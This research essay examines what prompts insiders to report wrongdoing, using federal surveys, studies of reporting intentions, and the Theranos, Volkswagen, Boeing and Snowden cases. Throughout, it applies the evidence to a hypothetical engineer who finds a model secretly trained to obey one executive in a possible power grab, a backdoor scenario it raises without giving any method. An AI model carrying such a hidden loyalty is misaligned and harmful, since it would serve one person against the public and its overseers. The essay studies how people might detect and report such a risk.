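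These data come from one base and are more than twenty years old. Near, Rehg and colleagues found that the types of wrongdoing also differed in their cost, the quality of the evidence and how widely the organisation retaliated. If safety problems were harder to prove than harassment, employees might have reported them less often despite caring about them more. Across all types, the most common reason for staying silent was a belief that nothing could be done.

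*Type of wrongdoing and whistle-blowing* (2011), a later study of management accountants, also found that reporting depended on the type of wrongdoing and that some types seemed more serious than others. It covered only financial fraud, so it could not compare financial losses with danger to people.

The federal survey could provide a better test. Bergemann and Aven accounted for the type of wrongdoing in some of their calculations but didn't publish a separate result for each type. Adding type to a model that already included the cost and frequency of the wrongdoing improved the fit by about 104 on a standard statistical measure, where chance alone would seldom produce more than 17. This comparison is only approximate because they weighted the answers to represent the whole workforce. Still, it shows that some types of wrongdoing were reported more than others of similar cost and frequency,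 though it isn't clear which.

The Board's data are public, so anyone could work out the rates. About 120 of the people whom Dungan and colleagues classified would have seen a danger to health or safety. That is enough to detect a gap of roughly 13 percentage points between the rates for danger and waste, but a smaller gap could easily go unnoticed. There may be no newer data, because Bergemann and Aven say that the 2010 edition was the latest with a section on whistleblowing.

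Even that test would leave out much of what worries people about a power grab. The Board's category follows the wording of the whistleblower law and covers only "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". That would easily include a cracked bolt in an aircraft, but probably not a model that might help someone overthrow a government in five years. An employee who had seen something similar to the latter would have had to tick "other serious violation", abuse of position, or nothing.

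Bergemann and Aven also found that observers were more likely to report wrongdoing that did greater damage. But 39% of observers did not know what the wrongdoing had cost, and the published results imply that they were about as likely to report as those who estimated the cost in the thousands of dollars or more. An insider who can't say how large a harm will be is therefore not necessarily less likely to speak. Each step in frequency, from "once or rarely" to "occasionally" to "frequently", multiplied the odds of reporting by about 1.6, perhaps because repetition makes an innocent explanation harder to believe. This could make the engineer less likely to report a secret loyalty, which might need only one training run.

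### Moral intensity in hypothetical cases

Surveys of past behaviour don't separate the features of a harm very well, but research on hypothetical cases might do better. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* reviews 217 studies of whistleblowing intentions. In more than half of them, participants said whether they would report a specific imaginary wrong, and only 30 covered intentions during past events. Of the seven studies on moral intensity, six found a link to reporting and one found only a partial link.

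The review defines moral intensity as "the strength of a person's morals" and lists it with personal factors such as moral courage and moral reasoning, not with features of the issue. Its finding therefore isn't direct support for applying Jones's model to whistleblowing. Some of the seven studies may have used Jones's sense, but their combined score can't show that people are less willing to report a distant or widely spread harm.

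The review sorts its findings into 119 themes. None of them is proximity to the victim, temporal immediacy, probability of effect or concentration of effect, the four components on which the engineer's problem scored lowest compared with the false blood result. The review's theme for closeness concerns the reporter's relationship with the wrongdoer.

Magnitude of consequences, which the surveys call severity, has much stronger support. All 14 studies that looked at severity found that people were more willing to report worse wrongs. *What Makes You a Whistleblower?* (Latan, Chiappetta Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) defines the seriousness of wrongdoing as an observer's estimate of the size of its consequences, which is nearly the same as Jones's magnitude. If an insider believes what the log implies, magnitude strongly favours disclosure. The 14 studies may slightly overstate the effect. *Examining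 Whistleblowing Intention* (Khan, Saeed and colleagues, 2022) also found that seriousness increased willingness to report among telecom employees in Pakistan, but it lists several earlier studies that found no effect.

Expected regret may be one reason why seriousness matters. Khan and colleagues found that employees who thought a wrong was more serious expected to regret staying silent, and that this partly explained their willingness to report it. An engineer can expect such regret even without a present victim, because he can imagine reading about the coup in five years and remembering the log.

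Two other findings in the review seem to favour disclosure of a power grab. In 18 of 19 studies, people were more willing to report wrongdoing when they felt personally responsible for reporting it, and the remaining study found the same when people could report anonymously. One study found that people were more willing to report intentional wrongs than accidental ones. A power grab is intentional, although the person who reads the log might still wonder whether the model learned its obedience by accident.

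### Intentions and actions

More people say they would act than actually do, as the postbox experiment showed. Their answers could still reliably indicate which circumstances make reporting more likely. The best-known attempt to check this is *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, a 2005 meta-analysis by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran. *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards* (Iwasaki, 2025) gives the meta-analysis's main results for intentions. Willingness to report rose with a supportive organisational climate and with supervisor support (r = .28 for each), and fell with the threat of retaliation (r = −.27). Length of service made almost no difference (r = .02).

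For comparison, Lee and Feeley found a correlation of .05 between a victim's identifiability and helping. The two figures come from different kinds of study, but if identifiability matters as little to reporting as it does to giving, an insider's decision would depend far more on his boss than on whether he could picture a victim.

Dungan and colleagues conclude from the 2005 analysis that predictors of intentions do not always predict actions. Iwasaki is less concerned, citing 2021 work in which Sebastian Oelrich found that the same predictors mattered in studies of intentions and of behaviour, though circumstances like the threat of retaliation had larger effects on behaviour. The federal survey does not fit this finding well, because fear of reprisal predicted only intentions there. Oelrich may still be right if reporting itself made some people more fearful. Hypothetical studies seem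 more reliable for showing whether a kind of harm matters to people than for estimating how many would act on it.

### A diffuse harm from car exhausts

Iwasaki's own study concerned a harm with no identifiable victim. In January 2020 he recruited 474 American adults online and kept the 315 who passed checks on attention and understanding. They imagined being an assistant manager at a car factory who discovers that new cars are leaving without a device that reduces harmful gases. This is illegal, and the supervisor does nothing about it. The assistant manager has a spouse and two children, and may suffer retaliation.

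The manager can tell the company's compliance department at once. The regulator has few staff and wants stronger evidence, which would take about four weeks to collect, and the pollution would get worse during that time. Participants first said how likely they were to report internally. Those willing to do so then said whether they would go to the regulator if the company failed to investigate. The others said whether they would go to the regulator instead.

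Iwasaki also measured how much each person cared about others by giving them six choices about how to divide money between themselves and someone else. He classed people who gave substantial weight to the other person's gains as prosocial, and those who mostly favored themselves as individualistic.

| Would probably report to | Prosocial participants | Individualistic participants |
|---|---|---|
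| The compliance department | 87% | 73% |
| The regulator | 81% | 64% |

Most people in both groups thought they would report air pollution, a harm spread across everyone who breathes the air. The group that was more prosocial in the money game was more willing to report it, even though the other person in the game had nothing to do with the pollution. This agrees with the federal survey, where general concern for the public predicted reporting. The percentages are surely too high, since the participants earned 60 cents for a few minutes' work and put no job at risk.

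Every participant read about the same pollution, so the study doesn't show whether a particular victim would have raised the figures further. To test this, Iwasaki could have told half of them that a faulty part was about to injure the owner of one particular car. The participants also knew that the company was breaking the law and that the harm would continue until someone stopped it, but an engineer who finds a secret loyalty may not know either of these things.

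Iwasaki is cautious about other kinds of crime. He draws on the experiment by Butler and colleagues to argue that the public can perceive environmental harm fairly easily, but that the harm from false financial statements is harder to see. A model's hidden loyalty seems closer to false financial statements, because its effects would be invisible until somebody used it.

He found that 73% of the participants who would not go to the regulator unpaid said they would for $200,000, about three times the typical American household's annual income at the time. That amount might cover what a factory manager could lose, but an AI engineer with valuable shares could need much more.

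### Civil servants and AI engineers

Federal employees had an official route for almost any complaint. Of the 1,764 whistleblowers in the survey, 1,405 reported only inside their agency, 272 reported both inside and outside, and 87 reported only outside. According to the Board, 0.6% of all employees who saw wrongdoing told the news media. If the executive controls every internal route, the engineer would have to report only to someone outside, as about one in twenty of these whistleblowers did.

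Concern for others did not reliably predict whether people reported inside or outside their organisation. Those who thought their organisation was fair, or said it had taught them how to report, were more likely to report internally. A public-spirited engineer may therefore be more inclined to report, but still take the evidence to his manager because he has always found the company decent. This could be the worst choice if the manager passes it to his superiors.

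Federal law also protected the federal employees, at least on paper. It forbids reprisals against civil servants who disclose an abuse of authority, among other things. They don't have to prove that they were right, only that a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts could reasonably agree with them. That standard would help someone whose evidence is a suspicious training log, but an engineer at a private company would need some other protection. Three-quarters of the civil servants still worried about having enough proof, so a lenient legal standard may not reassure people much.

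The survey also counted people as observers only if they had concluded that something illegal or wasteful was happening. This judgement corresponds to the first of Near and Miceli's two decisions, and Bergemann and Aven point out that it may depend on the person and the organisation. If the Board had sent the engineer its questionnaire while he was still trying to interpret the log, he would probably have answered no, and Dungan and colleagues would have counted him among the 34,463 employees who had seen nothing wrong.

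## What moved insiders at Theranos, Volkswagen and Boeing

Questionnaires can measure how many employees report wrongdoing, but they rarely record how one person got from noticing it to reporting it. Famous cases seem to show this. In popular accounts, young laboratory staff exposed Theranos out of concern for its patients, and people at Boeing spoke up out of concern for passengers. If true, these accounts would support the pessimistic argument about power grabs, since patients and passengers are easier to picture than the future subjects of an illegitimate government.

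In their testimony, complaints and interviews, most of the insiders talked about the people at risk, but almost never about a particular person. Something other than a new victim usually prompted them to finally go to a regulator or a journalist.

### Theranos

Theranos promised to run a full set of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip, using a machine called the Edison. John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who exposed the company in 2015, told NPR that he could not have done it without three former employees, Tyler Shultz, Erika Cheung and Adam Rosendorff (BTPM, 2022).

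Shultz complained first. According to KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos* (2016), he had been at the company for eight months when he emailed its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, on 11 April 2014. He objected that Theranos had doctored research and ignored failed quality checks, and the company's president, Sunny Balwani, sent back a withering reply. Shultz also complained anonymously to New York officials who ran a testing programme for laboratories. Longreads' *Theranos whistleblower shook the company and his family* (2016) says that this complaint was also about doctored research and ignored checks. According to BTPM, he was emboldened by finding that Theranos ran its quality audits on ordinary commercial equipment instead of the Edison.

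He did not need to know of an injured patient to do any of this. He does seem to have cared about patients, since KFF Health News reports that he wanted to protect their health and his grandfather's reputation. His grandfather, George Shultz, was a former US secretary of state who sat on the Theranos board. So the one specific person he is known to have wanted to protect was a relative on the company's side. George Shultz believed Holmes, and in Boston College's *Theranos Whistleblower Shares His Story* his grandson describes the family's rejection as the hardest part of the affair.

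Cheung handled patients' samples. In a talk transcribed as Amara's *Theranos, whistleblowing and speaking truth to power*, she said that before running a patient's blood, she would test a sample with known contents. In her example, the correct result for a marker of prostate cancer was 0.2, but the Edison gave 8.9, then 5.1, then 0.5. Similar failures happened nearly every day. When a check failed, staff deleted data points until it passed, a practice she testified had "no rules" and "no protocols", according to KTVU's *Elizabeth Holmes Trial*. When regulators sent samples to test the laboratory, the Edison and a conventional machine gave very different results, so Theranos submitted the conventional machine's.

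She spoke about patients more than Shultz did. She told the chief operating officer that she didn't feel right about testing on them, and he told her to get on with processing samples. She later told The Journal (2019) that the company's attitude was "There was just no care. Give the patient a number", which could refer to any patient. MassDevice's *Theranos whistleblower testifies to blood analyzer inaccuracies in Elizabeth Holmes fraud trial* recounts that a defence lawyer got her to acknowledge that the quality checks used control materials and not patients' blood. He wanted to weaken her evidence, but the point also matters for her motives, because it meant she could tell that many patients must have received wrong results but not which ones.

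The laboratory worker with the false blood result can look up her patient, so she can identify a victim more easily than Cheung could. Theranos's victims were more like the families in the Habitat for Humanity letters, where the charity had already chosen one family but did not reveal which. Such victims are identifiable only in the weakest sense, and that degree of identifiability made a modest difference at best in the experiments on giving.

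Cheung's timing also doesn't fit the popular version well. She and Shultz took their evidence to his grandfather over dinner, he dismissed it, and she resigned the next day. The Irish Times' *Theranos whistleblower testifies she was alarmed by company's blood tests* dates her time at the company to 2013 and 2014 and her report to federal regulators to 2015. In between, she knew that Theranos was still testing patients. She told her TED audience that she had started to wonder whether she was the crazy one. Then Carreyrou contacted her and mentioned that other people had raised the same concerns. A threatening letter from the company led her to call a lawyer, who asked why she didn't report to a regulator. That had never occurred to her, and she needed another month to write the complaint.

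In terms of Butler and colleagues' model, Carreyrou raised her estimate that reporting was right, and the lawyer gave her a place to report, which the model takes for granted. Concern for patients may well have motivated her all along, and she has said that "being silent was purgatory". But she had that concern throughout, so it can't explain why she reported in 2015 and not in 2014.

Rosendorff, the laboratory's director, was closest to harm with an identifiable victim. *Former lab director who helped reporter break Theranos story* (O'Brien, 2021) reports that he told the company to stop using the Edison for the hormone test that detects pregnancy, because its results were inconsistent, and testified that the company ignored him. A woman who had taken that test told the jury that it suggested she might be miscarrying when her pregnancy was fine.

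Yet when a prosecutor asked Rosendorff why he had talked to Carreyrou, he said he had felt "obligated from a moral and ethical perspective to alert the public", and didn't mention a patient. He also had his own position to think about. Holmes's lawyers argued that the law made the laboratory's staff, not Holmes, responsible for the accuracy of its tests. Before leaving in November 2014, he had asked the company to remove his name as director, and he had forwarded worrying emails to a private account because, he testified, "I wanted to protect myself". Dark Daily reports that he also considered a whistleblower lawsuit. He spoke to Carreyrou months after he resigned, when the opportunity came up.

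Days before Theranos launched its tests with the pharmacy chain Walgreens, he had also told Holmes that the potassium, sodium and glucose results were unreliable and asked for a few more weeks. So at least one Theranos insider warned about future harm, though only internally.

The harm turned out to be large. Federal inspectors who finished their visit to Theranos's laboratory in November 2015 found that its practices posed "immediate jeopardy to patient safety", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2016). A later laboratory director voided every Edison test from 2014 and 2015, and the company sent doctors corrected reports for an estimated 50,000 to 60,000 results, according to Dark Daily.

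### Volkswagen

No one can identify the individual people harmed by Volkswagen's emissions cheating. From 2008 the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. On the road, the cars gave off far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. These gases help form fine particles and ozone, which slightly raise the risk of heart and lung disease for everyone who breathes them.

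Steven Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health*, estimated that the excess pollution up to 2015 would cause 59 early deaths in the United States, with a plausible range from 10 to 150. Guillaume Chossière and colleagues (2017) estimated about 1,200 early deaths across Europe from the affected cars sold in Germany. Even afterwards, no doctor could identify which deaths the pollution had caused. In this respect, the Volkswagen case is closer to the engineer's problem than the Theranos case is, although Volkswagen's harm was already happening and the public could understand that dirty air is harmful.

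Outsiders found the discrepancy. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, drove three diesel cars fitted with emissions-measuring equipment. Their results, published in May 2014, showed that one of the two Volkswagens emitted up to about 35 times the permitted amount. American regulators then spent more than a year asking Volkswagen to explain.

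When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, it agreed to a statement of facts about its employees' conduct. In the autumn of 2006, engineers objected to the software as improper and raised the matter with a senior manager, who decided to go ahead and told them not to get caught. In August 2015, an employee defied supervisors' instructions and told California's regulator that some cars treated their emissions differently on the road and in the test. Volkswagen formally admitted the deception about two weeks later. The employee's disclosure came almost nine years after the engineers' objections and 15 months after outsiders had published the measurements.

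The statement gives no motive for the employee in 2015. By then the regulators were refusing to approve the next year's diesel models until they had an answer, which is enough to explain the timing. As far as the statement records, the engineers in 2006 objected to cheating and did not mention harm to anyone's lungs.

Volkswagen's engineers may have kept quiet for so long partly because they couldn't see anyone getting hurt, and nobody had published an estimate of the deaths until after the scandal broke. But those who had helped build the software would also have been confessing to a crime by speaking up. James Liang, an engineer who worked on it, was sentenced to 40 months in prison in 2017. In November 2015, the company asked employees to come forward by the end of the month and promised not to dismiss those who did. About fifty came forward, although the victims were still statistical.

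### Boeing before the crashes

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months. Lion Air Flight 610 went down off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a sensor sent wrong readings to a flight control system called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Edward Pierson was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, that built both planes. In *Statement of Edward F. Pierson*, Pierson (2019) told Congress that by June 2018 the number of jobs behind schedule there had reached more than ten times the normal level, recorded quality problems had risen by over 30%, and exhausted staff were doing work out of order. On 9 June he bypassed several managers and emailed the head of the 737 programme, asking him to stop the production line.

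That email is better evidence of motive than anything Pierson said later, because he wrote it more than four months before anyone died. He worried about building hidden hazards into the aircraft, and added that for the first time in his life he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane". The potential victims were statistical, since they could have been aboard any of hundreds of planes and there might have been none, but he made them concrete by imagining his own family as passengers.

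The manager assured Pierson that safety came first but did not stop the line. When they met in July, Pierson said he had seen the military halt operations over less, and the manager replied that the military "isn't a profit-making organization". Pierson retired on 1 August and shared the emails with a few colleagues, hoping they would watch for problems.

After the Lion Air crash he immediately feared that the factory had contributed to it, but he kept trying to work through Boeing. He called its communications office for weeks, wrote to the chief executive in December, argued with its lawyers in January and wrote to its board in February. He did not tell the board that he would go to federal regulators until 12 March 2019, two days after the second crash and 134 days after the first. During those months he had no job at Boeing to lose, and the 189 people on the Lion Air flight were already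 dead.

The second crash changed what Pierson believed about the company. Less than a month earlier, a Boeing lawyer had told him that nothing in the data suggested hidden defects. After another new plane from the same factory crashed, Pierson concluded that "Boeing would not take appropriate action on its own accord". His loss of confidence in internal reporting seems to explain the timing of his disclosure at least as well as sympathy for the victims does, since the first crash, in October, had already given him reason for sympathy.

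It is also unclear whether the crashes confirm Pierson's warning. Regulators concentrated on the design of MCAS, and the National Transportation Safety Board told him that his concerns about the factory lay outside its role. He thinks that faulty manufacturing may explain why the sensors failed on planes only months old. If he is wrong, he still foresaw a danger to passengers, but a different problem caused the crashes.

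During the same months, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety, had a forecast of statistical deaths. AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019) reports that an internal analysis after the Lion Air crash warned of as many as 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet. At the average toll of the two real crashes, that would be about 2,600 deaths. The agency did not ground the MAX until three days after the second crash. Its head testified that it had thought an emergency directive issued after the first crash would be enough, so officials may have cared about the predicted deaths but done too little because they believed they had already prevented them.

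### Boeing after 346 deaths

Curtis Ewbank designed cockpit warning systems and studied past crashes to learn how to prevent new ones. He filed an internal ethics complaint about the MAX in 2019, after both crashes. The Senate Commerce Committee later published his statement, which is dated June 2020 in the committee's index, *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report and Appendices*. In the statement, Ewbank describes problems he had noticed years earlier. He and others had proposed synthetic airspeed, a backup that can detect false readings from a plane's sensors, but managers rejected it because of its cost and because pilots might have needed extra training.

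He had already resigned once over his doubts, in 2015. He told colleagues then that he didn't think he could do any good at a company that squeezed its engineering budget while buying back billions of dollars of its own shares. He later returned. So between 2015 and 2019 he thought Boeing's practices were unethical, and possibly dangerous, but made no formal complaint.

Ewbank says he delayed because he feared retaliation and because he saw the overall pattern only when he looked back at several small events together, many of which had not seemed important when they happened. The second reason would also apply to an AI engineer who sees a shrinking permission one month, an unexplained data set the next, and an old test failing a year later.

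In his statement, Ewbank also recalls that when he raised concerns about the 737's unreliable sensors, his manager answered that Boeing only made changes after fatal accidents. A long list of nonfatal incidents was not convincing. The premise that people need a victim before they act seems to fit this manager, or at least the budget he worked with, much better than it fits the engineer who was trying to persuade him.

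After the crashes, Ewbank appealed to an engineer's duty to protect the public and objected to the chief executive's claims that the MAX had been safe as designed. He said nobody could be certain that synthetic airspeed would have saved the 346 people who died. In June 2020 he wrote to the Senate that the remaining problems "must be fixed before the 737 Max is allowed to return to service" (Gates, *Boeing whistleblower alleges systemic problems with 737 Max*). The deaths had made his case urgent, but fixing those problems could protect only future passengers.

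BBC's *Boeing whistleblower raises doubts over 787 oxygen system* reports that four other current or former employees contacted an FAA hotline after the Ethiopian crash. In 2021 Joe Jacobsen, a former FAA engineer, wrote to the family of Samya Stumo, who had died on the Ethiopian flight. His letter is the only report in this group addressed to a victim's family.

### Boeing's other aircraft

John Barnett was a quality manager in South Carolina, where Boeing was building the 787, though his story is often told alongside that of the 737 MAX. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *John Barnett on Why He Won’t Fly on a Boeing 787 Dreamliner*, he said he filed his first internal complaint in 2014 and took his case to a federal agency in January 2017, almost two years before the Lion Air crash. Fortune (2024) also notes that the fatal crashes involved the 737, not the 787.

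He said razor-sharp slivers of titanium up to three inches long were falling onto wiring under the cabin floor. He also said defective parts had gone missing, and he believed some had ended up in finished aircraft. He said 75 of 300 emergency oxygen systems didn't work when tested. The FAA confirmed the slivers and found that Boeing had lost track of at least 53 faulty parts. Boeing denied that its planes were unsafe and said it had removed the bad oxygen bottles before they reached any aircraft.

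No 787 had crashed when Barnett told the BBC in 2019 that he thought a crash was "just a matter of time" and that he prayed he was wrong. He had warned his family not to fly on one. But by his own account, he went outside the company after human resources closed his complaint, managers isolated him from other quality staff and blocked him from other jobs, and he began having anxiety attacks. Boeing denied harming his career. His federal complaint covered both the defects and his treatment, so his concern for passengers is hard to separate from his personal grievance, though he told his interviewer that he would fight about the treatment later.

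Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, spoke out after the MAX crashes, but about other aircraft. In *Written Testimony of Sam Salehpour* (2024), he told a Senate subcommittee that workers were forcing sections of the 787's body together and leaving small gaps unfilled. Boeing's rules required them to fill any gap wider than five thousandths of an inch, but in data on 28 planes, up to 98.7% of such gaps in certain sections were unfilled. He cited a Boeing researcher's presentation in which this sort of treatment cut an aircraft's safe life from 53,400 flights to 11,800.

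A plane that flies twice a day would take 16 years to make 11,800 flights, so Salehpour was warning of a harm that might not occur until the late 2030s, and some of the passengers at risk hadn't been born. Of the insiders in these cases, he is the most like the engineer with the training log in how far off the harm was. But he still expected a failure that could kill hundreds of people, and he said he was determined to prevent it whatever the effect on his career.

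Salehpour explained this with a story from the 1980s, when he shared his commute with an engineer who was desperately worried about the rubber seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineer's employer dismissed his warnings, the seals failed and seven people died. Salehpour had said ever since that he would speak up in the same position. So real victims did influence him, but they died in a different company's accident nearly forty years earlier.

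He first raised his concerns inside Boeing in 2021 and went public in April 2024. By then, managers had cancelled his meetings and moved him to another aircraft, and a supervisor had, he said, threatened him. Hamilton (2024), in *Boeing defends 787, 777 against whistleblower charges*, reports that Boeing defended the safety of both planes and denied moving him in retaliation.

The table compares the reports. Pierson appears twice because he made his first report before anyone had died.

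| Insider | Harm named | Victims | Before or after the harm | Apparent trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shultz, to Theranos and New York, 2014 | Doctored research, unreliable tests | Identifiable in principle, but unknown to him | After | Failed checks and misleading audits |
| Cheung, to federal regulators, 2015 | Wrong results for patients | Identifiable in principle, mostly unknown to her | After | Reporter's approach, legal threat, lawyer's advice |
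| Rosendorff, to a reporter, after leaving | Unreliable tests sold to the public | Identifiable in principle | After, though he also objected before the launch | Chance to speak to the reporter |
| Volkswagen employee, to California, 2015 | Hidden excess emissions | Statistical | After years of harm | Regulators' questions |
| Pierson, to Boeing, June 2018 | A possible crash | Statistical | Before | Worsening figures at the factory |
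| Pierson, to regulators, March 2019 | Further crashes | 346 identifiable dead, statistical future passengers | After | Second crash and Boeing's inaction |
| Ewbank, to Boeing, 2019 | Unsafe design of the MAX | The same | After | Crashes and executives' claims of safety |
| Barnett, to federal agencies, 2017 | A possible 787 accident | Statistical | Before | Failed complaints and alleged retaliation |
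| Salehpour, to the Senate, 2024 | Loss of a 787 or 777 | Statistical | Before | Years of failed complaints and alleged retaliation |

The appearance of one particular victim did not prompt the report in any of the table's nine rows. In four, the victims were still statistical when the insider spoke, not counting the future passengers whom Ewbank and Pierson wanted to protect after the crashes. The labels are approximate, and people often have several motives, but the table doesn't closely match the popular account.

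### The colleagues who kept quiet

All of these insiders worked with people who had seen roughly the same things. Shultz told NPR it was "an open secret within Theranos" that the technology didn't exist. Theranos had also sued a group of former employees and emailed the whole company about it, so the other employees knew they could be sued too.

The Boeing insiders describe similar silence. Several of Ewbank's co-workers told him that they saw the problems but feared for their jobs. Three of his former colleagues agreed with him in interviews with the *Seattle Times*, according to HeraldNet. BusinessDay reports that many current and former employees had discussed the MAX's problems privately. Salehpour invited about 30 people to a meeting on the gaps, but his manager cut the list. An applied mathematician gave him the data, and two other engineers had written a paper that supported part of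 his case. After he went public, several more told him they agreed but would not say so openly. In OPB's *Another Boeing whistleblower says he faced retaliation for reporting ‘shortcuts’* (2024), a former employee named Fischer said his friends at the company kept quiet "because they don't want to get fired."

The clearest example is a former Boeing mechanic who vividly imagined future victims but wrote to the Senate only in April 2024, though he had left the company in January 2018. In his anonymous letter, published by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024), he wrote that for six years he had had regular nightmares in which the 787s he had worked on fell out of the sky. He would not let his family fly on one built in South Carolina.

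He feared that managers had made him do something illegal by approving work nobody had inspected, so speaking up could have incriminated him. He had also lost his son a week before Boeing dismissed him. His letter is dated two days before Salehpour testified and within about a week of Salehpour's going public. The nightmares alone had not been enough to make him speak up. Perhaps the news that someone else had spoken made the difference, as the presence of two other objectors did for the students in Palermo, but the letter doesn't say.

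### Why famous cases can't give a rate

Nobody has counted how many people in these cases saw the wrongdoing and stayed silent, and without that number we can't tell whether visible victims make insiders more likely to report. If 15 people at Theranos understood how bad the tests were, the three whistleblowers were a fifth of them, but if 150 did, they were only 2%. The first figure would suggest that concern for patients is a powerful motive, and the second that it hardly matters.

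The choice of cases also distorts the comparison. Suppose 100 employees see wrongs with identifiable victims, another 100 see wrongs whose harm is diffuse, and 20 in each group report. Journalists cover half of the reports with identifiable victims, because they make better stories, but only a tenth of the others. The public then hears of ten whistleblowers from the first group and two from the second. Anyone who studied those twelve would conclude that insiders are five times as likely to speak when they can picture who is being hurt, although both groups reported at the same rate.

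The real filter is probably less extreme. The Volkswagen case became famous without an identifiable victim, and so did Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook. But a similar filter surely operates at Boeing, where the crashes led to the hearings that produced the testimony. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) presents seven people who contacted the committee about aircraft safety, which the committee was investigating because two planes had crashed. Without the crashes, Pierson's email of June 2018 would probably still be unknown outside Boeing.

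Successful warnings are even harder to find. If the manager had stopped the line and the inspectors had caught a bad part, there would have been no disaster, inquiry or famous case, only a costly delay that some people at Boeing might have thought unnecessary. Collections of well-known whistleblowers therefore underrepresent people who spoke early and were heeded. If someone prevented a power grab by reporting a training log, the report might look years later like an overreaction to a problem with a data set.

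The insiders' circumstances also shaped their explanations. Cheung was giving a TED talk, Rosendorff was a prosecution witness, and Barnett and Salehpour had accused their employer of retaliation. All of them had reasons to emphasise patients and passengers over anger, fear or ambition. Some of the most useful statements are less flattering, such as Rosendorff's wish to protect himself and Cheung's shame that her letter took a month.

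Complaints written at the time have a different bias. They tend to focus on broken rules, because a regulator can act on a broken rule but can't do much with an expression of pity. Shultz wrote to Theranos and New York regulators about failed checks and doctored research. He might have written the same complaint whether he was worried about patients or simply disliked bad science.

### What victims contributed

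Individual cases can still show that an insider does not need an identifiable victim to come forward, as the federal survey also suggested. Pierson in 2018, Barnett in 2017 and Salehpour in 2024 all reported a harm that had not happened, to people nobody could have named. Except for Pierson, who was about to retire, they say they suffered or risked something by doing so. Picturing the victims isn't enough either, as shown by the mechanic who had nightmares and by colleagues who knew as much and said nothing. Whether it makes disclosure more likely remains an open question.

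The cases also suggest that people make statistical victims feel real by imagining people they know among them. Pierson, Barnett and the mechanic all thought of their own families boarding the plane. Cheung now advises anyone unsure about acting to imagine the same thing happening to their children, parents or neighbours. Similarly, Moche and colleagues found that donors pledged more for twenty children after first considering one. The engineer could also think of his own family, since they would live under whatever government the executive set up. This might even come more easily to him than to a Theranos employee whose relatives had never used the company's tests.

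Several of these insiders had a personal stake in the wrong, which the engineer may not have. WBUR (2024) quotes Barnett on being the last line of defence before a defect reached the public: "Everything I put my name on, I'm certifying that it meets the requirements". Rosendorff was uneasy about having his name on the laboratory, and Cheung was running the samples herself. This fits the research on intentions, in which people who felt personally responsible for reporting were more willing to do it in nearly every study. Personal responsibility can also discourage disclosure once a person has signed something that could put him in prison, as it did for the mechanic and probably for some of Volkswagen's engineers. At an AI company, the equivalent of Barnett would be someone who has to certify that a model has no hidden loyalties and is asked to sign before he is satisfied.

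Deaths seemed to bring more people forward at Boeing, where four callers rang the hotline, Ewbank complained and Pierson went to regulators, all after the second crash. But a crash creates identifiable victims, confirms a disputed risk, discredits the company's assurances, and makes officials and reporters willing to listen. Any of these might have moved an insider who had hesitated before. Ewbank's manager had told him that incidents without deaths would not change anything, so an engineer who cared just as much about future passengers could reasonably have waited until somebody would take him seriously.

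These insiders also had standards that told them something was wrong without their having to meet a victim. Cheung knew the right answer was 0.2, Salehpour could compare a gap with five thousandths of an inch, and Volkswagen's engineers knew the legal limit for nitrogen oxides. The engineer with the training log has no such standard, because there is no agreed limit on how obedient a model may be to one man.

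## Insiders who disclosed harm to the public at large

Boeing's insiders could at least imagine a planeload of passengers. Edward Snowden, Daniel Ellsberg, Antoine Deltour and Frances Haugen exposed wrongs that hurt the public in general, so people do sometimes speak up without being able to picture a victim. The pessimistic argument about power grabs is only that such insiders are slower to speak, which can't be tested with four cases that are famous because somebody spoke. The cases do show what can motivate someone who has no particular victim in mind, and they help us judge whether the engineer with the training log would have a similar motive.

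### Edward Snowden and a broken rule

Snowden was a computer specialist who worked under contract for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the American government. In 2013 he gave journalists thousands of secret documents about the agency's surveillance. It was collecting data on the calls, emails and searches of people it did not suspect of anything, and hardly any of them could have known.

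In Michigan Public's interview *Edward Snowden Speaks Out* (2019), Snowden played down the surveillance itself, saying, "What it was about was a violation of the Constitution." He had sworn to defend the Constitution on his first day at the CIA, an earlier employer, and he regarded this oath as more binding than the secrecy agreement he had also signed. When he concluded that the government was secretly violating the Fourth Amendment, which limits its power to search Americans, keeping quiet felt to him like breaking that oath.

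A rule like the Fourth Amendment can give a whistleblower much of the motive that a victim would. Snowden didn't have to find anyone the surveillance had hurt. He told the German broadcaster ARD in 2014 that the abuse happens when an agency gathers the data, not when somebody looks at it. The engineer could similarly reason that the wrong was complete once someone had trained the model to obey the executive. But he can't cite the Fourth Amendment, and he probably never swore an oath.

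Snowden also told ARD that his "breaking point" was seeing James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, lie under oath to Congress. Clapper's office (ODNI) denied that he lied in its *Letter published January 3, 2014 in the New York Times* (2014), saying that the question surprised him and that he was thinking only about the content of Americans' communications.

The dates are a bigger problem for this account. Clapper testified in March 2013, but the House Intelligence Committee found that Snowden had begun downloading documents in bulk on 12 July 2012, a few weeks after a conflict with his managers. The committee was hostile to him, and a rebuttal from The Century Foundation called its summary "aggressively dishonest". But friendlier sources also suggest that he started before the testimony. The journalist Glenn Greenwald says in "Snoop Snoop Song" (*Harper's*, 2013) that Snowden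 first emailed him in December 2012. A review of Snowden's memoir in the *London Review of Books* dates his decision to investigate the agency to around his 29th birthday, in the summer of 2012.

The testimony may have removed his last hesitation, but it can't have been his original motive. It may have become more important in his memory because a lie under oath makes a clearer story than years of growing unease.

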